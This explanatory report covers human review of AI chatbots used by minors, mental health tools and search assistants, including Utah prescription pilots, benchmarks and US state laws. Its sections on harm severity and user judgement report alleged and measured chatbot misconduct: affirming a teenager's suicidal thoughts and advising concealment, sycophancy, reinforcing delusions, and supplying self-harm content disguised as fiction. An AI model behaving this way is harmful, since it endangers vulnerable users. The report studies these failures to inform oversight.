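# Human Review of High-Risk AI Services: Chatbots Used by Minors, Mental Health Tools and Search Assistants

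## What human oversight of an AI service consists of

Human oversight of an AI service means that people watch what the system produces and step in when it could hurt someone. The service might be a chatbot that answers a teenager's questions, a program that renews psychiatric prescriptions, or a search engine that writes an answer above its list of links. A company, clinic or public body decides which outputs a person reads, when they read them, and what they may do about them.

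*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity. An organisation assigns people to the role, trains them, and expects them to monitor the system and intervene. They succeed to the extent that they make harm less likely and less severe. A user who happens to spot a wrong answer is not an overseer in this sense. Yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that providers of consumer chatbots leave much of the checking to users, posting a notice that the system can make mistakes and recommending that people check what matters.

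Here, "high-risk" has the everyday meaning that a bad answer could seriously injure the reader. The European Union's AI Act uses the same term for a legal category, which does not cover every service that is dangerous in the everyday sense.

### In the loop and on the loop

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields: aviation, where an operator had to prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where a person had to authorise the consequential act; and machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model. The term is still used loosely. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies it to any AI system that includes human feedback or intervention as part of its operation. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), an expert group's advice to the EU, listed "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command"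 as ways to ensure oversight.

Two stricter definitions are more useful to people who build or inspect such a system. A human is in the loop if nothing takes effect until a person approves it, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while people watch, step in on selected cases and adjust it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. One way to tell which arrangement a service uses is to check whether it keeps giving answers when the reviewer is away. If it does, the reviewer is on the loop rather than in it.

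Being in the loop and being on the loop can be hard to tell apart in practice. Baum and Laux argue that requiring a human's approval differs in kind from giving a human limited time to veto, although an older ten-level scale of automation places them side by side at levels 5 and 6. If a chatbot holds each reply for twenty seconds so that a moderator can stop it, the moderator is on the loop, because the reply still goes out if the moderator is reading something else. A mandatory sign-off, however routine, puts the person in the loop.

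Having a person in the loop is not necessarily safer than having one on the loop. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on everything meets the definition of in the loop but protects nobody. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person on the loop may do more good than such a reviewer, partly because someone whose approval keeps the process running has less distance from it. Their argument is conceptual, and experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers actually approve errors.

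### The path of one message

Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot late in the evening that nobody would miss them, and the model replies within seconds. A person can influence the outcome at six points, and can prevent less at each later point.

Human oversight starts before launch, when designers decide who may use the service, which subjects it refuses and what it does when a user mentions suicide. Testers then try to provoke bad answers, sometimes as a "red team" that plays hostile or vulnerable users. This work can prevent whole classes of harmful replies, but only those that somebody thought of. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing cannot cover everything an AI agent might do, because its makers built it for tasks they did not specify. The argument also applies to open-ended chat, where nobody can list the messages in advance. Baum and Laux count rules set beforehand as a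 form of human control on the loop, provided that people can inspect how the rules work in operation and revise them.

The next form of oversight is approval before sending, or pre-publication review, in which a person approves, edits or rejects an AI answer before the user sees it. After the AI has written a harmful answer, only this review lets a person keep the user from seeing it. But the user has to wait for the reviewer. At eleven at night, the teenager may get no reply until morning, and leaving such a message unanswered is also dangerous.

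In post-send review, a person reads the answer after the user has received it and corrects it or follows up where needed. Baum and Laux hold that review after the event changes later outputs but not the one already sent. The consequences of that answer may take longer to arrive, however. If a teenager reads bad advice about a medicine at nine and would act on it at noon, a correction or a telephone call in between can still help. The value of post-send review therefore depends on whether the reviewer acts before the user does.

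People cannot read every conversation on a large service, so software selects some for review. A flag is an automated signal that a conversation may need a person's attention, and it appears when the suspected risk reaches a threshold. "Threshold" also refers to the level of risk at which a reviewer must act. The reviewer may then escalate the case, which means passing it to someone with more expertise or authority, or to a parent, clinician or the police. Review usually comes too late to prevent the first bad reply and misses conversations that the software failed to flag, but it can interrupt a conversation that is getting worse and bring help to the user.

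Sampling fills part of that gap. Reviewers draw conversations at random and grade the answers. If the teenager's conversation turns up in a sample three weeks later, reviewing it will probably not help the teenager, but it can reveal a fault that the flags missed and lead the company to retrain the model or change its rules. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this "systemic" oversight of patterns across many cases from "real-time" oversight of single outputs.

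The last point of oversight is the complaint, when a user, a parent or a doctor reports a wrong answer and someone investigates. By then the harm has often happened, and the procedure depends on a user recognising that the answer was bad. Complaints also matter to what Gaube and colleagues call "compliance" oversight, in which an official enforces legal or contractual duties, because they come from outside the company's own records.

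*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) points out that oversight scales further when people do not have to watch events as they occur, and predicts that reviewing later will become more common for this reason. However, this kind of review does the least for the person in the conversation.

### A service that changes position

An organisation can require human approval before an AI's decisions take effect, then remove that requirement as evidence comes in. Utah has written this approach into its agreement with Legion, a company whose AI renews maintenance psychiatric medication such as antidepressants but does not hold open conversations. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a licensed physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and must agree with the AI in more than 98% of them, which allows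 at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, and must agree in more than 99%, which allows at most nine disagreements. After that, review moves to monthly random samples.

At any stage, the system must pass the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. Legion also sends the state a monthly report on renewals, agreement with physicians, complaints and adverse outcomes. This small service therefore has human oversight at nearly every point on the path.

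Agreement is a convenient yardstick with an obvious weakness. A physician who approves everything without reading it would produce a perfect score.

An earlier Utah pilot was still in its first stage about three months after it began. Doctronic's AI renews nearly 200 common medicines, and Fortune (2026) reported a plan for doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each medication category and 10% of interactions after that. At the three-month point, every request still needed a practitioner's authorisation, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no report of a serious safety incident. An outside red team had found potential weaknesses under hostile use, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical patients.

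Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, released while it was still in its first phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The 91% figure is rough because the sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. Still, it shows the purpose of requiring a doctor's authorisation. A doctor who disagrees can stop the renewal, whereas under later review the prescription would already have gone to the pharmacy.

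### How good is a flag?

Four figures describe any detector. To illustrate them, suppose a school nurse glances at the hair of 100 children to decide who needs a proper check for head lice. Ten of the children have lice. The nurse picks out eight of those ten, and nine of the 90 who do not have lice.

- **Base rate** is the share of all cases in which the problem is really present: 10 in 100, or 10%.
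- **Sensitivity** is the share of real cases that the detector flags: 8 in 10, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone: 81 in 90, or 90%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that turn out to be real: 8 in 17, or about 47%.

The glance is fairly accurate by the second and third measures, yet more than half of the children sent for a check do not need one. The same glance would have even lower precision in a school where fewer children have lice. For an AI service, the cases are users or conversations, and the problem is a danger such as a risk of suicide. Sensitivity determines how many people in danger the reviewers never hear about, and precision determines how much of the reviewers' day goes to false alarms.

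A person still has to act on a correct flag. According to Gaube and colleagues, reviewers can do this only if the relevant information is available, they notice it and interpret it correctly, they have the authority and skill to act, and a workable action exists. A contractor who sees a worrying message but cannot reach the user or anyone near them has the information but no workable action. Gaube and colleagues warn that such a design creates an illusion of control, in which people are held responsible for harm they have no means to prevent.

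Two human tendencies make even a well-equipped reviewer less reliable. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, mostly affects people who approve answers. The vigilance decrement, which is a person's declining ability to detect rare events the longer they keep watch, mostly affects people who wait for something to go wrong.

### Three settings

The service determines which of these arrangements are possible. Chatbots used by minors include general assistants as well as companion and tutoring apps. Mental health tools range from narrow systems like Legion's to programs that hold supportive conversations. Search assistants write direct answers to queries on any subject.

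| | Chatbots used by minors | Mental health tools | Search assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | An uncertain part of a very large total | Often the patients of one clinic or programme; more for public apps | Billions |
| Time for a check | Seconds, while the chat is running | Minutes or longer for routine requests; very little in a crisis | Almost none |
| Who the user is | A child whose age the provider may not know, usually with a parent somewhere | Often an identified patient with a clinician and a medical record | Anyone, often without a name |
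| Can designers foresee the questions? | The main dangers, yes; the conversations, no | Largely, in a narrow tool; much less in open conversation | No |

The services differ greatly in scale. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users of all ages, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). To protect the minors among them, a provider first has to identify them. Doctronic's founders spoke to Fortune of tens of thousands of patients in the first year. They also said that a renewal takes less than half an hour from the first message until the prescription is ready. That leaves time for a doctor to look at the request, which a live chat does not.

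Search is the hardest of the three to plan for. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the written summaries in its search results, and over 1 billion for AI Mode, its conversational search. Google has long said that 15% of the queries it receives are new to it, a figure that Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* discusses. The company counts its daily searches in billions. Even two billion would include 300 million new queries a day, and no team could write approved answers to those in advance.

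The queries are also becoming harder to classify. AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones, and one in five involves voice, images or documents, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Google is merging both AI features with ordinary search, so someone who types a few words about chest pain may receive a machine-written answer without choosing to consult an AI.

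## Why human review is called for in these three settings

The argument for human review has four premises. A bad answer can do severe, irreversible harm. The person who receives it may be unable to recognise that it is bad. The system's automatic safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. And when someone is hurt, a person or an organisation has to answer for it. If all four hold, a company cannot rely on the software or the user to stop a harmful answer, so it has to enable someone else to do so. The evidence is stronger for some premises than for others, and some of it has changed considerably during 2026.

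### How severe the harm can be

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from southern California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to PolitiFact's report on the court papers, they allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant, affirmed many of his thoughts, gave him information that could help his plans, advised him against leaving a sign that his family might notice, and offered to help with a farewell note. The parents also say that OpenAI's own monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, according to the public defender Eliza Orlins in *Objection*.

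OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied responsibility for it. The company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had shown risk factors long before he used it. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also argued that he had broken its terms of use and that his parents had quoted his chats selectively. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check whether either side quoted them fairly. The case was still pending when PolitiFact wrote about it, and none of these statements is a court finding.

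By both accounts, OpenAI's system had detected possible danger. The parents' figures indicate that its software flagged hundreds of messages, while OpenAI says the chatbot responded to signs of danger more than a hundred times. A person who read the flagged messages could have judged whether yet another referral to a helpline was enough.

Megan Garcia brought an earlier case in 2024 against Character Technologies, whose service Character.AI lets users talk with invented characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after, she alleges, becoming obsessed with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company denied the allegations. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) notes that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits that several families had brought over teenagers' suicides. A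 settlement does not establish whether a product caused a death.

Adults have died in similar circumstances. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29 and had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" while her parents, best friend and human therapist knew nothing of her suicidal thoughts. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, counts at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in the previous year. These links do not show that the chatbot caused the deaths. People other than the user can also be in danger, which is why the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada raised the question of when OpenAI should alert the police.

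The only large estimate of how many people at risk use these services comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. PolitiFact used the first figure to calculate that 1.2 million people a week have such conversations about suicide, based on the 800 million users ChatGPT had at the time. NPR calculated 1.35 million, based on 900 million users. With the 1.2 billion users that Mediasat reported in 2026, the same rate would give 1.8 million.

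That last number assumes that the rate has not changed since October 2025, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially because such conversations are rare, so small differences in measurement have a large effect. The company also has to accept some false positives to find most of the real cases. The estimate is based on what people wrote, and most people who write such things will not attempt suicide. Even so, if only 1% of 1.8 million people received a dangerous reply, that would be 18,000 people in a week.

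An organisation deciding on review needs to know that people at risk use the service and that a wrong reply to them could be fatal. Both are well established for general chatbots, so it does not need to settle whether a chatbot caused any particular death. The case is weaker for a narrow tool such as Legion's for prescription renewals, because a doctor can often correct a mistake before it does lasting damage. For search assistants, the risk depends on the query. An error in a written answer about a medicine can injure someone, but most queries carry no such danger.

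### Whether users can recognise a bad answer

Leaving users to check a chatbot's answers works badly when they hope to hear that a harmful belief is true, because chatbots tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. User checking may work for a programmer who can run the suggested code and see whether it fails.

Cheng and colleagues, whose results Peart and colleagues summarise, found that 11 widely used models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating other people. In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, participants given a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Flattery therefore seems to bring users back, which would make them a poor check on these services. Tone is also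 a poor guide, because in controlled studies people have rated AI replies as more empathetic than replies by humans and more supportive than answers by therapists.

Newer models are less likely to simply agree with users. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI models, found in August 2026 that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model. The range for three older models, GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, was 69% to 82%. But the worst of the newest models still reinforced delusions or mania in more than a third of the simulated conversations, and a person in a psychotic episode is among the users least likely to notice.

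For teenagers the evidence is more indirect. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on technology, argues that teenagers and parents see a chatbot do well at homework and assume it is equally reliable on mental health. This is a plausible inference, but the testers examined chatbots and did not measure teenagers' judgement.

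Some users do recognise a harmful answer, at least afterwards. In a survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, which Peart and colleagues cite, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, and 11% of those users, or roughly 80 people, said they had received harmful information about suicide. The survey could not count people who received such information without realising it was harmful.

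### Whether safeguards weaken in long conversations

Common Sense Media ran its tests in autumn 2025 with psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. The testers used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI while posing as teenagers with conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders, self-harm and psychosis. They had teen accounts on all except Claude, which is for adults only. Some tests used one explicit message, while in others the symptoms emerged gradually, as they might with a real teenager.

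The chatbots often replied appropriately to a single clear message but did much worse in longer exchanges. They overlooked signs, which the testers called "missed breadcrumbs", followed irrelevant details, or offered medical and lifestyle explanations for a psychiatric emergency. The assessment rated the risk as unacceptable and advised teenagers not to use chatbots for emotional support. It did not study what happened to real teenagers, or whether parental alerts and other measures outside the chat made up for the failures. In October 2026 the organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute gave the same rating to OpenAI's newer teen version in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, based on tests that OpenAI disputes.

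OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer, and it worked on that problem. According to Digital Trends, the company now reports that newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. This improvement largely resolves the concern for users who say openly that they want to hurt themselves, but many people in distress do not say so openly.

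Peart and colleagues designed an experiment around this difference. Three community mental health workers in London helped them write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each one, a user asks for help with everyday tasks over 21 messages and also mentions five worrying things, such as poor sleep or withdrawal from friends. The researchers put all five into the last message in one version and scattered them through the conversation in another, keeping everything else the same. Two of the mental health workers decided how strong a good response should be in each case, from gently suggesting that the user seek support to setting the task aside. Where they differed, the researchers used the milder answer. The table gives the results for the final reply.

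| Model | Met the support workers' standard: cues together | Met the standard: cues scattered | At least suggested support: cues scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

Both versions had 21 messages, so length alone cannot explain the gap. Having to connect small remarks made far apart weakened the replies. The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the remarks were scattered; only one did, in a single scenario. A flagging system that scores each message by itself is likely to miss these connections too.

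The experiment has limits. The scripted user never answers a question about their wellbeing, and 21 messages is short compared with the months of conversation in the Rottenberg case. A Claude model graded the replies, so the grades may be biased toward the two Claude models that came out best, although one of the researchers checked 80 grades and agreed closely with them. The researchers tested the models through the developer interface, without the instructions and filters that companies add to their apps. Transluce had access to both versions of several models and found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer.

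Other tests from 2026 had similar results. *DistressBench* (2026), from the company Scale AI, scored 25 models on 718 conversations using criteria written by clinicians. The best model satisfied 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. Scores were lower in multi-turn conversations (68.5%) than in single exchanges (74.2%). In 35.3% of the cases where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one step that would have directed the user to help. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on 300 role plays about suicide designed by clinicians at the company Mpathic. The six models tested handled explicit risk better than unclear cases.

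In Transluce's larger study, which covered more than 50,000 simulated conversations and 77 versions of models, obvious failures were less common in the newer models, which almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. These models still went along with some requests that looked like ordinary tasks, such as a piece of fiction whose details suggested that the user was writing about their own death. A reply may recommend a helpline and supply the text anyway. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios in *Study* (2026) that models are not good at detecting such requests.

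*ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a study in which ChatGPT Health showed crisis-line alerts in some lower-risk scenarios but not in some higher-risk ones. The tool also understated the urgency of more than half of the cases that physicians judged to be emergencies.

The premise therefore needs rewording. In late 2025 it was fair to say that safeguards faded over a long conversation, but by late 2026 the more persistent problem is danger that nobody states outright. This problem varies so much between models that a company has to test the one it uses.

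### Who answers for the outcome

Accountability, unlike the other premises, is partly a moral claim, which experiments cannot settle. Evidence can still show whether anyone is answerable now. In the Raine case, OpenAI has argued that much of the responsibility lies with a 16-year-old who broke the terms of use. His family's lawyer replied that the boy had used the chatbot in the way its makers had programmed it to act. American courts have left the underlying question largely open. Peart and colleagues note that a judge in a case against Character.AI declined to rule that a chatbot's output is protected speech, and that by October 2025 no court had decided whether the law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts also covers AI-written text.

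The premise supports only the need for a named person with the authority to change or stop the service, and for records that let others reconstruct what the system produced and who knew about it. It does not establish that somebody must read the conversations. A company can be liable for a defective product without employing reviewers, as a brake manufacturer is. Review can even make it less clear who is responsible, if it creates the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues warn about.

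According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the parents of Mathias, who was from Lebanon and died in April 2026, allege that at about two in the morning on 30 March he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. They also allege that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities in the 23 days before his death. No court has tested these claims. If they are accurate, no one was responsible for deciding whether to wake his parents that night.

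### The case against more review

Many people who confide in a chatbot have no other source of help. In England, only 47.7% of people aged 16 to 74 with symptoms of a common mental health condition reported receiving medication or therapy, according to figures Peart and colleagues collected. An estimated 1.7 million people were on mental health waiting lists there in 2025, and in a survey of more than 14,000 users of community services, 42% said they had got worse while they waited. In the United States, 157 million people live in areas with a shortage of mental health professionals. A rule that slowed chatbots down or drove them out of mental health support would leave these people with less help.

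Users also report benefits more often than harm. In the Mental Health UK survey, 66% of those who had used a chatbot for their mental health found it beneficial, and 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis, while 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These are people's own impressions, and nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot. Subtracting the 9% from the 20% would not give the net benefit either, because a death matters more than avoiding a bad evening. Still, a reviewer who counts only the harmful answers will miss most of what the service does.

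Delay is itself a harm. Ease of access was the most common reason users in that survey gave (41%), ahead of long waits for other support. Delay is a strong objection to having reviewers approve replies in open conversation before they are sent, but a weak one to having them read flagged conversations afterwards, which doesn't make the user wait.

Privacy is a harder problem. In one experiment, people spoke to a virtual interviewer on a screen. Those who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing personal information, and displayed sadness more intensely, than those who believed they were talking to a person. If users learn that strangers may read what they write, some will probably write less, though the experiment did not test what people do when they know that someone might later read a small share of conversations. The same finding also supports human review. Rottenberg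 told a machine what she did not tell her therapist, so only the machine's operator was in a position to notice. A company cannot offer both complete privacy and human help for people who disclose to nobody else. It can limit the harm by telling users plainly when a person may read a conversation, and by having few people do it.

The remaining objection is that money spent on better models may protect more people than money spent on reviewers. OpenAI took this approach in its first response to the Raine lawsuit. Within about a week, it announced that it was beginning to route conversations with signs of acute distress to models that apply its safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The results since then support the objection. No team of reviewers could have reached every conversation in which older models encouraged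 a delusion, and better training removed most of these replies at once. In Peart and colleagues' experiment, a company could have gained more by switching models than by almost any plausible increase in staff.

But someone has to find a model's failures before anyone can train them away. Clinicians wrote the criteria for *DistressBench*, and support workers set the standard that four out of six models missed. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that the test found models have improved but still have trouble asking for the right context and judging urgency. Better models reduce the number of cases that need a reviewer, but the remaining cases tend to be ambiguous, so a company needs fewer reviewers with more training.

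### Deciding how much review a service needs

An organisation can turn the premises and objections into five questions. It should ask them separately about each function of a service, because the same chatbot may explain algebra and talk to a suicidal teenager.

**How severe** is the worst harm that could plausibly result if a user acted on a bad answer? If it is only an inconvenience, reviewing random samples and having a good complaints procedure are enough, and the other questions hardly matter.

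If a harm can be reversed, reviewing a response after it is sent may protect the user as well as prior approval would, but a person has to be able to act before any permanent harm occurs.

**Vulnerability.** Children, people in a mental health crisis and people without medical knowledge often would not notice a bad answer, or would act on it anyway. If they use this function, the organisation should not count the user's own judgement as a safeguard.

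Whether human review can protect a user depends on how long the user can safely wait for a reply, how long the reviewer needs, and how long it takes until the user acts. If the reviewer can finish within the user's safe wait, approval before sending is feasible. If the reviewer needs longer but can finish before the user acts, review after sending can help. If the reviewer needs longer than both, review cannot protect this user, though the company may still learn from it. In the Habib case, as the parents describe it, a reply was due within seconds, but there were 23 days in which to follow up.

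Reviewers may not recognise a bad answer, though organisations often assume they will. Psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Clinicians also misjudge people they have met. Of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact. Not all of these judgements were errors, because risk can change after an appointment. On written cases, humans have done better than models. Peart and colleagues cite a comparison in which 16 therapists responded inappropriately 7% of the time, against at least 20% for the models of the day. The practical way to test reviewers is to plant known bad answers among ordinary ones and count how many they catch. Reviewers should see the whole conversation, because a person who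 sees only the last message can miss scattered warning signs as easily as a model can.

Applied to four functions, the questions give quite different answers.

| Function | Severity and reversibility | Would the user notice? | Time for a person to act | Would a reviewer recognise the error? | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining algebra to a pupil | Low; a teacher can correct it | Sometimes | Days | Yes | Samples and complaints |
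| Renewing an antidepressant | Can be serious; often reversible if found early | Rarely | Minutes to days | Usually, with the patient's record | Approval before sending at first, then post-send review and samples |
| Open chat with a distressed teenager | Possible death | Often not | Seconds for the reply; hours or days for follow-up | Often, if trained and shown the whole conversation | Immediate automatic crisis response, prompt reading of flagged chats, samples of the rest |
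| Search answer about a medicine | Possible serious injury | Rarely | None before display; usually no way to reach the user later | Yes, a pharmacist would | Expert testing and limits on topics before launch, then samples |

If a function could cause a death, its users cannot judge the answers, and no reviewer could both recognise an error and act in time, adding reviewers only makes it look safe. The organisation then has to narrow the function, hand the user to a human service, or withdraw the function. In 2025, Common Sense Media concluded that chatbots' emotional support function should be withdrawn for teenagers. Whether that conclusion still holds depends on the model and on how quickly a person can reach the teenager.

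## What the law requires

Some places have set a legal minimum for how much review a service needs, but most are low. Illinois requires a licensed professional to approve an AI-written treatment plan. California requires chatbot companies to refer suicidal users to a crisis service and will soon require more for children. Utah requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is a machine. The European Union has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they do not apply yet and will cover few chatbots.

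*AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 US states during 2026. By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot laws. Several states focused on minors because a White House executive order discouraging burdensome state AI laws made an exception for child safety. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would bar companion chatbots for minors and require companies to verify ages, but it would not require anyone to review what a chatbot writes to children.

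### Approval by a professional

Illinois comes closest to requiring pre-publication review. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, allows AI to generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans only with "review and approval by the licensed professional". Therapists may also use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for supporting work such as preparing notes. They keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". Clients must consent in writing before AI records or transcribes their sessions.

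Even with approval, a therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". The last ban could reduce safety, because a program that scans a client's messages for suicidal intent seems to be detecting a mental state, and the Act has no exception for emergencies. A therapist in Illinois may therefore be unable to use the automated flags that most large-scale oversight depends on.

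The Act also forbids companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. It exempts self-help materials and educational resources that do not purport to be therapy, so it probably does not cover a general chatbot that someone confides in. The state can fine companies up to $10,000 per violation. IDFPR, the Illinois department that enforces the law, describes it as protecting patients and the jobs of qualified providers.

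Nevada passed a related law in 2025, Assembly Bill 406. It prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental or behavioural health care.

California nearly adopted a more flexible version of the Illinois rule. GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces the bill, which would have let AI detect emotions, assess how urgently someone needed therapy, and converse with patients if a licensed professional reviewed and approved these uses. A conversational tool that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for the purpose would not have needed that approval. The bill would also have protected therapists from discipline for faults in software that their employers required and they could not control. The Illinois Act has no such protection, so a therapist there may have to answer for a system that only the vendor can change.

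California's SB 903 passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

### Detection and referral in a crisis

California's SB 243, which has applied since 1 January 2026, bars companies from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of the protocol. Software can do all of this, and the statute does not require a human reviewer.

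The law covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time, whether or not they are sold as artificial friends. Customer service bots and some others are exempt. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can meet this definition, according to *AB 1988* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. JCOTS likewise found no useful policy distinction between chatbots marketed as companions and those that people simply use as companions.

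From July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued, as Health Law Advisor's *Novel AI laws target companion AI and mental health* explains. This number will be hard to interpret, because a company with few referrals may have few users in danger or a detector that misses many cases. To find out which, someone would have to read a sample of the conversations that the detector did not flag.

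The PAUSE bill, AB 1988, would have gone further and put a person into the live conversation. Its first version made the chatbot stop for 20 minutes after a repeated crisis statement. In April 2026 its author, Assembly Member Gail Pellerin, replaced the timer with human review. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) gives the amended text, which works in two steps:

1. When the system detects a "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicates a desire or intent to harm oneself or others, the chatbot warns the user and displays the 988 crisis line. The system must judge the statement in context and not by keywords alone.
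2. If it detects a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot stops replying. It may not resume until a human moderator has read the statement in context, decided what to do under the company's policy, and recorded the reasons. The moderator can end the pause, close the account, or notify contacts or the authorities.

Under this arrangement, a human moderator decides only whether the conversation may continue. The bill's findings are based on crisis counselling research, according to which interrupting rumination can reduce emotional intensity and impulsivity. But the bill set no deadline for the moderator. A user who made a second statement late on a Friday could have seen a crisis line on the screen but received no reply from the chatbot all weekend. The original 20-minute limit would have avoided this problem, but nobody would have read the conversation.

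The bill passed the Assembly and then stalled in the Senate, where Pellerin had three committee hearings cancelled in June 2026.

### Alerts to parents

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, in September 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. A company must determine whether a user is a child or apply most of the child protections to everyone. Before launching or substantially changing a companion chatbot, the company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

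Public descriptions of Adam's Law tend to overstate its rule on parental alerts. The press release California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists notice to a parent among the requirements when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, gives the company a choice. It must do at least one of two things:

- notify the parent as soon as practicable, if the child's account is linked to a parent's and the notice would not put the child at risk of serious harm; or
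- give the child a quick way to connect directly to a crisis line.

A company can therefore comply without telling any parent. If this law had applied to the conversation Mathias Habib's parents describe, the company could have complied by providing a button that called a crisis line.

The duty is firmer after harm occurs. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

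The choice can be defended because some children are in danger from their parents, many have no linked account, and a crisis counsellor may respond better than a frightened parent. But a suicidal teenager may not press the button, and then no adult knows. The law also applies only when "the operator determines" that a threat is credible and imminent, and it does not specify whether a person or a program makes that determination.

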